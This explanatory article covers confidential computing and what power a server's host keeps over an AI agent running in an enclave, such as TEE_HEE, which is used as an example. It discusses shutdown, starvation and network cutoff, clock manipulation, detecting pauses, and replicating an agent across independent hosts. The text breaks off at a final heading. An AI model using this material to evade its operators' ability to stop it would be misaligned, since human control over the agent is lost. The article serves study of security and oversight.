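# How a server's operator can stop, starve or cut off an AI agent running in a secure enclave

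## What an enclave protects, and what the host still controls

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which a program can run. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, can neither read nor alter that program, and neither can the machine's administrator. Processor makers now sell enclaves mainly for cloud computing, where a customer's program runs on somebody else's server. Cloud customers could already encrypt their data on the disk and on the network, but the data had to be unencrypted in memory while a program worked on it, and whoever ran the server could read it there. Enclaves are meant to protect the data in memory too.

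If nobody outside can read an enclave's memory, a program inside can hold a password or a cryptographic key that no human has seen. Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and from Teleport and Flashbots, which work on the Ethereum blockchain, used this to build TEE_HEE, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to decide what to do, and then does it) with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The software generated the account's password and the wallet's key inside the enclave and kept them there. For the first seven days, its makers could not post in its name. A timer then revealed the account's credentials to an administrator.

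TEE_HEE's makers presented it as an agent that no human controlled, but it still ran on a server, and they conceded that they could "pull the power plug" on it. To tell whether an agent whose keys no human holds still depends on its server's operator, we need to know what control the enclave takes from the operator and what it leaves.

### How a host runs a machine it cannot read

Older enclaves, such as those of Intel's SGX, usually hold one part of an application. Newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer that exists in software, with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The word "enclave" covers both kinds. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) predicts that most future development will go into confidential virtual machines,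 because ordinary applications run in them without changes.

Every virtual machine needs a hypervisor, the software that starts it and gives it processor time, memory and network access. The hypervisor belongs to the host, the party that runs the physical server and its system software. In ordinary cloud computing, the hypervisor can read and write all the memory of the virtual machine, called its "guest". *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains what changes when the guest is confidential.

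Both kinds of guest run in the same loop. The hypervisor fills in a control block and issues the VMRUN instruction. The processor switches to the guest, which runs at nearly full speed until something interrupts it, such as a request for a device, an attempt to use an address with no memory behind it, or a signal from outside. The processor then saves the guest's registers (the small stores that hold the values it was working on) and returns control to the hypervisor, with a code for why the guest stopped. The hypervisor handles the cause and issues VMRUN again, repeating the loop millions of times a second.

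AMD's SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor's loop in place but encrypts the guest's memory and saved registers. A security processor on the chip generates a key for each guest and never releases it in readable form. The memory controller uses that key to encrypt what the guest writes to memory and decrypt it when the guest reads it back. Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor swap one encrypted page for another, or restore an old one, because the hypervisor decides which physical page each guest address maps to. So the hardware also keeps a table of each page's owner, and a swapped page triggers a fault that the guest can catch. Intel's TDX does a similar job with privileged firmware that runs between the guest and the hypervisor.

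The hypervisor still begins each turn of the loop by issuing VMRUN. If it stops doing so, the guest stops running. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) point out in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* that no design of this type can guarantee a guest processor time while the hypervisor is untrusted.

### What attestation proves

Over a network connection, an enclave looks like any other computer. A remote user can tell the difference through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of which program the enclave loaded.

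*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's trade body, describes a typical sequence. Someone who wants to check what a machine is running sends it a random challenge. The machine passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which gathers measurements of the software, usually including a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program is altered. The hardware signs the measurements together with the challenge. The checker then tests the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program, and confirms that the reply contains the challenge, which rules out a recording of an earlier session. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard terms. The machine is the attester, the signed material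 is evidence, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. A bank acting as the relying party might refuse to deal with a system until it has seen a satisfactory result.

For TEE_HEE the relying party is anybody who doubts that the agent runs itself. The developers published the source code, so that a doubter could build the same program, work out its fingerprint and compare. Reading the code shows that the program never hands out the wallet's key, and that it gives up the account's password only once the seven days are over. The signed report also has a field that the program fills in for itself, and TEE_HEE put the name of its X account there after it had changed the password. Someone else's agent could put its wallet's public key in the same field. (The public key is the half that lets others check signatures but not make them.)

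The fingerprint in the report identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, since the hardware will also sign the fingerprint of a program with a back door. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that the report contains no evidence of where the machine is, so a server in a garage and one in a guarded data centre produce identical reports. ANSSI complained in 2025 that customers of commercial clouds could not attest every step of a confidential virtual machine's start-up, because the cloud provider supplies the first code that runs.

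The attestation evidence describes the machine at the moment the hardware signed it. Evidence signed at noon can show that the right program was there then, but not whether the operator will let it run at one o'clock.

### Three security properties, and liveness

Security engineers usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a firm that keeps its payroll on a rented server, confidentiality means that a technician at the hosting company cannot look up what anyone earns. Integrity means that the technician cannot change a salary of 3,000 to 30,000. Availability means that the payroll program runs and responds on the day salaries are due.

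The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of an enclave requires assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, but not of availability.

Computer scientists call the missing part liveness, the guarantee that something required will eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property forbids something bad, and a run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the break. A liveness property requires something good, and every finite run must have some infinite continuation that satisfies the property, so however long the good thing has failed to happen, it still could. One of the paper's examples is starvation freedom, the property that a program keeps making progress, which a host can violate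 by starving its guest.

### Who holds which lever

"The host" can hide more than one party. Flashbots distinguishes three roles:

- The operator of the confidential virtual machine deploys and maintains the software image that runs inside it.
- The host manager runs the server's operating system and the hypervisor.
- The hardware provider owns the physical server and the building it stands in.

In a managed cloud, the cloud provider is the host manager and, as Asad and colleagues note, typically owns the hardware too. If a customer rents a bare server and runs the hypervisor on it, the operator and the host manager may be the same party, with a different party providing the hardware. A developer who runs an agent on a machine at home fills all three roles.

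The host manager has most of the power. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that the host keeps full control over the guest's resources, including processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can deny them at any time. Their account covers both AMD's and Intel's technology. The hardware provider can intervene more crudely, through the power supply, the cables and the drives. The operator of the confidential virtual machine may have little power over it. TEE_HEE's machine had no administrator login, and its developers could influence it only by stopping it altogether. An operator could write a stop command into the image before launch, but anyone who read the code and checked the attestation would know about it.

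| Lever | Effect on the program | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|
| End the machine | Stops at once and loses whatever it held only in memory | Host manager; hardware provider, by cutting the power; usually also the operator, as the customer |
| Refuse processor time | Freezes in mid-task, and carries on from the same point if the host resumes it | Host manager |
| Withhold or slow memory | Stalls at the first address with no physical memory behind it, or runs slowly | Host manager |
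| Delete the disk | May run on from memory for a while, but cannot recover its saved data after a restart | Host manager; hardware provider, by removing the drives; usually also the operator |
| Cut or delay the network | Goes on computing, but its messages arrive late or never | Host manager; hardware provider |

None of this takes special skill. Red Hat's *Removing and Deleting a Virtual Machine*, a page from an ordinary administrator's manual, gives one command that stops a guest immediately, though this can corrupt its files, and another that removes a guest and all its storage.

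### An agent that must pay once a day

Suppose an agent runs in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server. When it first started, it generated the private key to a wallet, and the key has never left the enclave. The agent's only duty is to send a fixed sum to the same recipient every day. It writes out each payment, signs it with the key and sends it to the payment network.

The host can copy the guest's memory and registers, but it gets only encrypted data. It cannot forge a payment without the signing key, because the network accepts only payments with a valid signature. To change the amount inside the enclave, the host would have to tamper with the program's memory, and the hardware would detect the tampering. After the payment leaves the enclave, changing the amount or the recipient makes the signature invalid, because the signature covers both.

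Fixing the sum in the program matters because the host could otherwise influence it. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the host controls the data passing between a guest and its devices, and can feed the guest false values. An agent that looked up an exchange rate over an unprotected connection could run correctly and still sign for an amount the host chose.

All of this assumes that the enclave works as designed, which is optimistic. ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Flashbots cites researchers who extracted the keys behind Intel's attestation by attaching equipment to a server's memory bus. A host that mounted such an attack might gain access to the wallet. Even a perfect enclave would leave the agent in a weak position, because the host can stop the payment from being sent without breaking the enclave.

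If an agent has a payment due at midnight, the host can pause the virtual machine an hour before and resume it an hour after. It can also let the agent write and sign the payment, then drop the message, because, as *Network-level Censorship*, a post on the Flashbots forum, explains, all of an enclave's traffic passes through the host's network software. Encrypting the message hides its contents from the host but doesn't stop the host from dropping it. A cut connection is worse for an agent like TEE_HEE, whose language model ran outside the enclave, on a service called OpenRouter. Without a network, it would have had no model to make decisions.

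The daily deadline makes the promise easier for the host to break. "The payment eventually goes out" is a liveness property, which the host can violate only by holding the payment back forever. With the deadline, the promise becomes "a payment goes out before each midnight". This is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definitions, because a missed deadline can't be undone, and a delay of a few hours is enough to break it. The deadline also helps the recipient, who knows by midnight if something went wrong. Without it, they could wait for months and the promise still wouldn't be definitely broken.

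Pausing or delaying the agent leaves its wallet intact, but shutting down its machine may make the money in it unrecoverable. Weerasena and colleagues explain that when an AMD guest shuts down, the hardware invalidates its encryption keys, and nobody can recover what was in its memory. If the wallet's key existed only there, the host, the developers and any new copy of the agent can never move the money. The agent could have saved the key to an encrypted disk, but the host can delete the disk. Even if the disk survives, the restarted agent has to unlock it, and ANSSI describes two ways of doing that. The unlocking key can be tied to the same physical machine, which the host runs, or a third party can release it after checking an attestation, in which case the agent depends on that party as well.

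## What specifications and formal proofs say about availability

AMD and Intel both publish threat models for their confidential virtual machines, listing the attacks that the design should withstand and those it doesn't cover. Both exclude attacks in which the host refuses to run the virtual machine.

### The manufacturers' threat models

In its white paper *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020), AMD splits availability into two parts. The first protects the host, so that a guest can't keep the hypervisor from running or make the physical machine unusable. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back control or end a guest "without the consent of that VM". The second would protect the guest, for instance with a minimum running time, but no version of SEV offers this.

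*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of AMD slides for a Linux security conference, lists things a malicious cloud provider might do to a guest, such as replaying old memory, attaching malicious devices or altering the guest before launch. Customers don't have to trust the provider not to do these things, but they do have to trust it for availability, which in Powell's words means that it "pushes the run button for the guest repeatedly".

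Asad and colleagues class the omission of availability as an architectural exclusion, which AMD does not intend to close in a later version, since nobody can enforce availability against an adversary who controls the power switch. They write that customers who need availability should get it through spare copies, more than one cloud provider, or a service-level agreement (a contract in which the provider commits to a standard of service).

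Intel takes the same position in its white paper on TDX. The hypervisor still controls the machine's resources, guests get no power to deny service to the hypervisor, and protecting a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective". *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* (Kleen and Reshetova) also leaves this protection out of scope.

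*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of TDX that Google carried out with Intel's help. The reviewers found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a guest and four that leaked confidential memory from TDX's own firmware. Intel fixed all five. The hypervisor's ability to keep a guest from running would not have counted as a vulnerability, because availability is not among TDX's security objectives. According to the paper, the host can starve both the guests and TDX's trusted firmware of resources.

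Some of the protections work by stopping the guest. Intel's hardware stores a short check value with each line of a guest's memory. If somebody corrupts the memory, the value won't match when the guest next reads it, and the guest terminates while its neighbours keep running. Kleen and Reshetova likewise say that the safest default for the guest's operating system after any corruption is a kernel panic, a deliberate halt. They also want it to halt if the host drops the signals that a guest's virtual processors send one another. This is sensible for the agent that must pay once a day, since a missed payment is usually better than a wrong one. But it also means that a host can make the agent miss a payment by tampering in a way that the guest detects.

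### A formula for availability

A threat model states what a system's designers intend it to protect against. Weerasena and colleagues, two of them at the University of Florida and one at AMD, wrote a version of AMD's threat model that a computer can check.

The formal model represents a run of the machine as a sequence of states, m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on. The adversary controls the hypervisor and can start, pause and terminate guests, but cannot directly change a guest's private state. Availability means that two conditions hold at every step i.

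Host-side liveness:

curr(mᵢ) = v ⇒ ∃j ≥ i: curr(mⱼ) = h

Guest-side liveness:

curr(mᵢ) = h ∧ Ready(Sᵥ(mᵢ)) ⇒ ∃j > i: curr(mⱼ) = v ∧ Sᵥ(mⱼ) ≠ Sᵥ(mᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| mᵢ, mⱼ | The state of the whole machine at step i, and at another step j |
| curr(m) | Which of the two is running in state m: v for the guest (the virtual machine), h for the hypervisor |
| Sᵥ(m) | The guest's own state, as part of the machine's state m |
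| Ready(…) | The guest has work to do and is not itself waiting for anything |
| ⇒ , ∧ | "Implies", "and" |
| ∃j | "There is some step j such that" |

The first condition is that whenever the guest is running, the hypervisor will run at some later step. The second is that whenever the hypervisor is running and the guest is ready, at some later step the guest will be running and its state will have changed. Requiring a change of state rules out a host that enters the guest and interrupts it before it has done anything.

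Weerasena and colleagues define Sᵥ loosely. Where they state the formula, they describe Sᵥ as the guest's lifecycle state, with RUNNING and DEACTIVATED as examples. Under a literal reading of that description, a healthy guest that stayed in RUNNING for a whole year would fail the condition. The condition makes sense if the guest's state also includes its registers and memory mappings, as it does earlier in the paper.

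They also express guest-side liveness as a comparison of two runs. In the first, nobody interferes with the guest, and it finishes. In the second, the hypervisor is hostile. Availability requires the guest in the second run to eventually reach a state equivalent to the one it reached in the first. For example, if the agent sends a payment in the first run, it must also send it in the second, though there is no deadline for doing so.

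"Some day" is a weak guarantee because neither version sets a time limit. A host that let the guest execute one instruction a year would satisfy the formula, which makes the guarantee useless to an agent with a payment due every midnight.

### What the check found

To test the conditions, Weerasena and colleagues modeled AMD SEV in Rosette, a language made for this kind of reasoning. The model represents SEV as tables and the commands that change them, and leaves out the circuitry. One table holds each guest's lifecycle stage, its owner's policy and its keys. Others record which encryption key belongs to which guest and which memory pages hold encrypted data. The commands include LAUNCH_START, which sets up a guest, ACTIVATE, which links it to its encryption key, and DECOMMISSION, which deletes its keys. The model covers the original SEV and the later protections for registers and memory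 integrity.

Rosette uses symbols where an ordinary test would use particular values, such as guest 42 and one page of its memory. It passes the resulting logical constraints to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying them. For example, to check that only a page's owner can access it, the researchers have Z3 search for a case in which anything other than the owner can. If no such case exists, the property holds throughout the model.

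The model passed all 14 confidentiality and all seven integrity properties. Of the two availability properties the paper describes, it passed host-side liveness and failed guest-side liveness.

In one run that breaks guest-side liveness, the hypervisor launches a guest, the guest becomes ready, and the hypervisor never enters it. At every later step, curr(m) is h and the guest is still ready. No rule of SEV forbids this run. Weerasena and colleagues credit the newest version, SEV-SNP, with reducing some denial of service because it rejects corrupted memory mappings that might otherwise crash a guest, but this does not help a guest that the hypervisor never enters.

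The formal verification of the host-side result is weaker. The code printed in the paper has the solver look for a run in which the hypervisor regains control, and reports a pass if there is none. It should look for a run in which the hypervisor never regains control. The code also works on finite lists of states, while liveness concerns runs that may never end. AMD's white paper still supports the conclusion, because it describes a physical timer that interrupts the guest and returns control to the hypervisor.

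The failure of guest-side liveness shows that the hardware allows a host to stop running its guest. It does not show how often hosts do this. A commercial cloud has an obvious financial incentive to keep a paying customer's guest running, but attestation cannot verify that incentive.

### Why the result covers other designs

Weerasena and colleagues apply the negative result to every confidential virtual machine with an untrusted hypervisor. They are right to do so, because the argument relies only on the hypervisor's control of processor time, not on how AMD's chip encrypts memory or tracks page ownership.

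Intel's TDX puts trusted firmware between the hypervisor and the guest, but this extra layer doesn't protect the guest's running time. The hypervisor calls the firmware, and the firmware enters the guest. Intel describes the firmware as giving the hypervisor an interface to create, delete and schedule guests, so the hypervisor still chooses when to call. If it makes no call, the guest stays frozen, as it would on an AMD machine whose hypervisor had stopped issuing VMRUN. To prevent this, a designer would have to take scheduling away from the untrusted hypervisor, as the makers of some research processors have done.

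Cloud providers need host-side liveness because many customers' guests share one machine. If a guest could keep a processor indefinitely, one faulty program could hold up everyone else's work, and the provider could not look inside the encrypted guest to see what had gone wrong.

Even an honest provider needs to be able to stop a guest without its cooperation, because maintenance also requires pauses. Swidowski and colleagues explain how a provider moves a running TDX guest to another server before replacing hardware or patching firmware on the first. The host copies most of the memory while the guest runs, then briefly stops the guest, transfers its processor state and starts it on the new server. The guest takes no part in the move and does not detect it.

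The host's property and the guest's can both hold at once. A scheduler that gives every program a turn satisfies both halves of the formula, and a well-run cloud more or less does this. But AMD also guarantees that the host can end a guest at any time, and a host that does this to a guest that is ready to run violates guest-side liveness.

### Taking the result and withholding it

Even if the host runs the enclave, it might take the program's result and keep it from others entitled to it. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) studies this problem for computations that two parties carry out together. Such a computation is fair if neither party can obtain the result and deny it to the other.

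"Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors" models an enclave with two operations that the machine holding it can call. "Install" loads a program. "Resume" runs the program on an input and returns the output to the machine with an attestation. The program runs only when the machine's owner calls "resume", and the output reaches no one else unless the owner passes it on.

Alice and Bob want to exchange signatures on a contract, and neither wants to be bound while the other is free. Suppose first that they have no special hardware and follow a ten-message protocol in which Alice sends Bob the last message.

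Alice can stop before she sends the tenth and last message. By then she has received everything she will receive, so she can produce Bob's signature. If the protocol is fair, Bob must be able to produce hers without the tenth message, so the protocol is still fair with only nine. Bob sends the ninth, and the same argument removes it. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves Alice and Bob holding each other's signatures without having communicated. That could happen only if each could forge the other's signature, so no fair protocol exists.

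Pass and colleagues call this proof folklore and warn that the formal version is subtle, because two parties can compute certain other functions fairly without any hardware. The proof rules out a method that works for every function.

Giving Alice and Bob an enclave each does not help if the enclaves have no trusted clocks. The enclaves can exchange the signatures in secret and withhold them from Alice and Bob, but must eventually release them. If the release depends only on which messages have arrived, one enclave releases the other party's signature first, and its owner can cut the connection before the other enclave receives the messages it needs.

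A trusted clock, one that the machine's owner cannot set, changes this. Pass and colleagues give a protocol for two parties who both have enclaves with such clocks:

1. Alice and Bob each give their signing key to their own enclave.
2. The enclaves set up an encrypted channel and exchange what they have received. Each can now compute the result, but neither releases it.
3. Each enclave sets a release time of 2^λ rounds, where λ is a number chosen in advance and a round is one tick of the shared schedule. If λ is 10, the release time is round 1,024.
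4. The enclaves take turns sending acknowledgements. An enclave that receives one halves its own release time, to 512, then 256, then 128, and so on.
5. If both owners let the messages through, the release times shrink to almost nothing after λ turns, and both people get the signed contract.

Alice can cheat by cutting the connection once an acknowledgement has lowered her enclave's release time to round 64. Bob's enclave then never receives the reply that would have lowered its own release time from round 128 to round 64. Alice gets the contract in round 64, and Bob gets it by round 128. The two release times are never more than one halving apart, so whenever she cuts the connection, Bob waits at most twice as long as she does.

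Without the clocks, Alice could cut the connection at the start, tell her enclave that round 1,024 had come, and read the contract immediately, while Bob's enclave would still be withholding it from him.

### When only one party has an enclave

Suppose that Alice keeps her enclave, with its trusted clock, and Bob has only an ordinary computer. Pass and colleagues prove that no protocol can then be fair for every function. (The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes the same.)

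A protocol can require Bob to wait until round 64 before computing the result, but nobody can make him wait. If he could compute it then without receiving anything more, he can compute it now by running his software as though the rounds had already passed.

The proof again removes messages one at a time, this time tracking the delays. Suppose an honest run takes g rounds. If Bob breaks off, he can wind his own clock forward, so any result he can get reaches him by round g. Fairness then gives Alice hers within some reasonable function of g, such as 2g. When the next message is removed, Alice breaks off instead, and the permitted delay may grow. When the message after that is removed, Bob breaks off again, and the count returns to g. The delays therefore stay reasonable down to the protocol with no messages. That protocol is impossible for the same reason as before.

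With two enclaves there is no such reset, so the permitted delay grows with every message removed until it is exponentially long. A guarantee that Bob gets the contract "eventually" then means little, and the contradiction disappears. This is consistent with the working protocol, whose release times start out exponentially long.

One enclave with a clock is still enough for some tasks. Pass and colleagues give the example of a coin toss between two people who don't trust each other. Without special hardware, whoever sees the coin first can stop the protocol if they dislike the result. If Alice stops on every 0, and Bob then tosses a coin of his own, Bob ends up with a 1 three times out of four.

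Now suppose an enclave on Alice's server tosses the coin. The enclave spends two rounds setting up an encrypted channel to Bob. In the third round it tosses the coin and sends him the result, which Alice can't read. If nothing reaches Bob by the end of that round, he tosses his own coin. The enclave shows Alice the outcome only in the fourth round. She can still block the message to Bob, but she has to decide before she knows what it contains, so blocking it gains her nothing. A host that could see an agent's answer before deciding whether to block it, and restart the agent until it liked the answer, would have much more control over the outcome.

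### What fairness does for an agent on a rented server

In the two-enclave protocol, Bob gets his contract in round 128 because he wants it and keeps his own machine switched on. An agent on a rented server depends on the server's operator to keep the machine on.

Suppose such an agent sells a file to a customer, Carol, and both use enclaves with trusted clocks. The protocol protects Carol from the agent's host. If the host lets the agent collect the money and then cuts the connection, Carol's enclave still releases the file to her, at most twice as late as the agent got the money. The protocol doesn't protect the agent in the same way. If Carol gets the file in round 64, the agent is due its money by round 128, but it can use the money only if the host runs it again, and a trusted clock can't force the host to do that.

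Fairness also permits an outcome in which nobody gets anything. If the host breaks off near the start and λ is 128, the wait until the release time is longer than the present age of the universe, even at a billion rounds a second. This is still fair, because neither side has gained an advantage. Fairness therefore does little to deter a host that wants the agent's sale to fail and has no interest in profiting from it, although it does deter a host that wants the result for itself.

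### One host or several

The formula of Weerasena and colleagues has a single hypervisor, h, and the guest cannot run anywhere else. The fairness protocol likewise gives each party one enclave on one machine. Neither result covers an agent with copies on several hosts.

Suppose the payment agent ran on five servers with five independent owners, and any one copy could send the day's payment. The owner of the first server could still freeze the copy there, as the proof allows, but the payment would fail only if the other four owners also stopped theirs. Asad and colleagues recommend this kind of redundancy to customers who need availability. However, all five copies need access to the signing key, and they must not pay five times. The redundancy also depends on the owners being independent. If they all rent their machines from one cloud provider that runs the hypervisors, that provider can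 still stop all five copies.

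## Experiments on processor time and clocks

The fair exchange between Alice and Bob works only if their enclaves have clocks that the machines' owners cannot set. The agent that must pay before midnight also needs such a clock to tell when midnight is. Several research groups have tested how far a host can distort the time an enclave measures. Others have built small computers that guarantee a protected program its share of the processor, even after an attacker has taken over the operating system.

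### Slowing a clock made of software

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Aion Attacks*, studied enclaves of Intel's SGX, which gave programs no trusted high-resolution clock in hardware. Developers made do with software timers. One thread of the program runs a loop and adds to a shared number on every turn, and the other threads read that number when they want the time:

elapsed time = (second reading − first reading) × time per tick

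The developer measures the time per tick once, and the program then treats it as constant. But the time per tick depends on how fast the processor runs and how quickly it can update the number in memory, and the host can change both.

The better timers can detect interruptions to the loop, so Huang and colleagues slowed it down instead, in two ways. The first uses the overheating protection in Intel's chips, which makes a chip sit idle for a fraction of the time. A host with administrator rights can trigger this with a single command, even on a cool chip. The second keeps pushing the shared number out of the cache, the fast memory on the chip, so that each update has to wait for the slower main memory. A program without special rights can do this.

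Designers of software timers had allowed for a slowdown of about four times, the ratio between a typical processor's highest and lowest clock frequencies. On two Intel machines, Huang and colleagues slowed the timer by 37 to 39 times with the overheating trick alone, and by up to 202 times with both methods together, so that a day would register as about seven minutes.

Huang and colleagues attacked timers that helped enclaves detect spying through the cache. Slowing a timer let the spying go undetected. An agent that used the same kind of timer to wait for a deadline could miss it, and would need a second clock to discover that the first had slowed down. The researchers argue that no software timer could resist these attacks on the processors they studied.

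### Hardware clocks in TDX and SEV-SNP

Processors also have a time-stamp counter, which goes up at a fixed rate. A confidential virtual machine can read it directly, but in 2020 a hypervisor on an AMD machine could still alter the result. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) describes how the hypervisor could choose a multiplier and an offset for the value its guest saw. If it set both to zero, the guest read zero. The guest could detect a hypervisor that intercepted the reading, but changing these two settings required no interception.

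*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) summarises how Intel and AMD now protect a guest's counter from the hypervisor. If a hypervisor shifts the counter of an Intel TDX guest while the guest is stopped, the hardware raises an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the guest. AMD's SecureTSC feature gives each SEV-SNP guest a counter that rises steadily whatever the hypervisor does.

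A counter still doesn't give the date. It starts from an arbitrary point, when the machine powers up, and software converts the count to ordinary time by asking a server on the network (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025, *SoK*). The server's reply passes through the host, which can delay it.

The standard protocol, NTP, uses four times. The guest sends its request at T₁ and gets the reply at T₄, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at T₂ and replies at T₃, by the server's clock. The guest then corrects its clock by

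((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

A guest that sets its clock from a time server assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. Suppose the guest's clock is right, it asks for the time at noon, and the server answers at once, but the host holds the reply until one o'clock. The server's timestamp matches the guest's clock when the request is sent, but is 60 minutes behind it when the reply arrives. The guest averages the two differences and sets its clock back by half an hour.

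A guest with a protected counter can defend itself because it can tell that the exchange with the time server took an hour. If the guest accepts only replies that are signed by an honest server and arrive within a second, the host can't push the guest's clock more than half a second off. Without a protected counter, the host could also hide the delay.

### What a paused program can find out

A paused program executes nothing, so it can't detect the pause while it is happening. How much it can learn afterwards depends on its clock. In a TDX or SEV-SNP guest with a protected counter, the counter keeps rising during the pause, so the next reading shows the gap.

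An SGX enclave may get less information about a pause. A feature called AEX-Notify runs a routine chosen by the developer each time the enclave resumes, so the program can detect that it was interrupted, but not for how long. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the host can hide the length of any pause by setting the counter back to roughly where it stood when the pause began.

Even an accurate clock doesn't help if the host pauses the program between reading the time and acting on it. Suppose the payment agent reads 23:00 and concludes that it has time, but the host immediately pauses it until 01:00. When the agent resumes, it continues from the same point and signs the payment as if it were on time. For SGX, TriHaRd suggests that the program treat reading the time and acting on it as one step, and use AEX-Notify to check that nothing interrupted that step. The agent would still miss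 the deadline, but it would discover that it was late and could say so in its next signed message.

Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) sorted the ways an enclave can track time into five levels and concluded that not every application needs accurate real-world time. A program that must make a payment by midnight, for example, does need it.

### Clocks that check one another

Several enclaves can also compare their clocks. In Triad, an SGX enclave that has just resumed requests the time from neighbouring enclaves and moves its own clock forward if theirs is ahead. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, rebuilt Triad, whose original code is not public, and attacked it. Because every enclave follows the fastest clock, one hostile host can speed up its own enclave's clock and push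 the clocks on honest machines ahead of the real time. A payment agent on one of those machines would then make payments before they were due.

TriHaRd, the same group's replacement for Triad, lets an enclave compare its clock with its neighbours' clocks but never copy their time. The enclave can't give out the time until enough neighbours agree with it. In a simulated attack that slowed one clock in a cluster of three, the clock lost 93 milliseconds every second under Triad, or more than two hours a day. Under TriHaRd, it stayed within 0.13 milliseconds of the right time.

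In exchange for this accuracy, the attacked enclave was unable to give the time for 40% of the test. In TriHaRd's threat model, the attacker wants the clock service to stay available so that its users don't notice the manipulation. A host that wants to stop an agent has no such reason to keep the clock available, and can cut it off along with everything else.

### Guaranteeing a program its turn

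A program can use a good clock to detect that it has lost processor time, but preventing the loss requires taking control of scheduling away from the untrusted software.

Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) built a system called Aion, unrelated to Huang and colleagues' attacks of the same name. It runs on Sancus, a lightweight processor for small embedded devices, and puts the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, inside an enclave. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *sancus-riot* page, the scheduler has exclusive control of the timer. When the timer goes off, the processor returns to the scheduler, whatever the rest of the software is doing.

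One loophole remained because programs sometimes need to run a few steps without interruption, and a hostile program could abuse this to keep the processor forever. Alder and colleagues changed the hardware so that no program can block interruptions for longer than a fixed limit.

This gives each protected program a strict deadline, even when an attacker can run any code outside the enclaves. The number of protected programs must be limited because they share one processor. If ten programs take turns of at most 10 milliseconds each, none waits more than 90 milliseconds for its next turn, but each additional program increases the maximum wait.

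A program on such a device can also attest the scheduler when it starts, so it can check what controls its running time. Attestation on an ordinary cloud server does not allow this. But the prototype is very different from a cloud server. In his dissertation, *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution* (2023), Alder calls the work a "first step" for lightweight processors.

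### The drone test

Jinwen Wang and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis built RT-TEE (2022) for drones and cars, whose control programs need access to sensors and motors as well as the processor. It runs on ARM's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world for a large operating system such as Linux and a secure world for protected programs.

RT-TEE schedules processor time in two layers. A small trusted scheduler divides the time between the secure and normal worlds, and each world has its own scheduler for its own programs. The normal world's scheduler can be complex, because a fault in it can waste only that world's share of the time. Two monitors control untrusted software's access to devices. One checks which device settings the software tries to change, and the other limits how long the software can keep a device busy.

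Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, tested RT-TEE on a drone simulator, using flight data recorded in a machine hall in Zurich. The attacker had already taken over the normal operating system and used it to halve the processor's frequency while the drone was working out its position. With an ordinary TrustZone system, the flight path was off by more than three metres at one stretch, enough to crash the drone into the machinery. RT-TEE's device monitor blocked the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

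The test shows that a trusted scheduler isn't enough on its own, because a system that guarantees running time also has to protect the processor's speed. A task that needs 6 out of every 10 milliseconds at full speed needs 12 at half speed, so it misses its deadline even if the scheduler gives it the whole processor.

### Ringmaster

Programs in secure enclaves usually lack many operating system services, such as files and network connections. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that lets these programs use Linux without depending on it.

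A program that asks Linux to read a file normally waits for the reply, so a hostile Linux can freeze the program by never replying. With Ringmaster, the enclave puts its request in a queue in shared memory, keeps running, and checks for the reply later. A small trusted operating system schedules both the enclaves and Linux, and Linux can't stop it from taking back the processor. Urgent signals, such as those to a drone's autopilot, go through separate drivers that Linux doesn't control.

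Habeeb and Chen ran this on a Raspberry Pi 4 aboard a real quadcopter. Data reached the enclave at nearly one gibibyte per second, and throughput was at most 3% lower than for ordinary programs. If Linux does not provide network service, the flight controller continues to stabilize and direct the drone.

A payment agent would benefit much less from this than a drone. Without its network, a drone can still avoid crashing, which is the most important part of its job, but a payment agent can't deliver a payment, even if it writes and signs it on time. Habeeb and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover the loss of services such as the network, and they say that the remedy depends on the application.

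### Whether the guarantee would survive on a rented server

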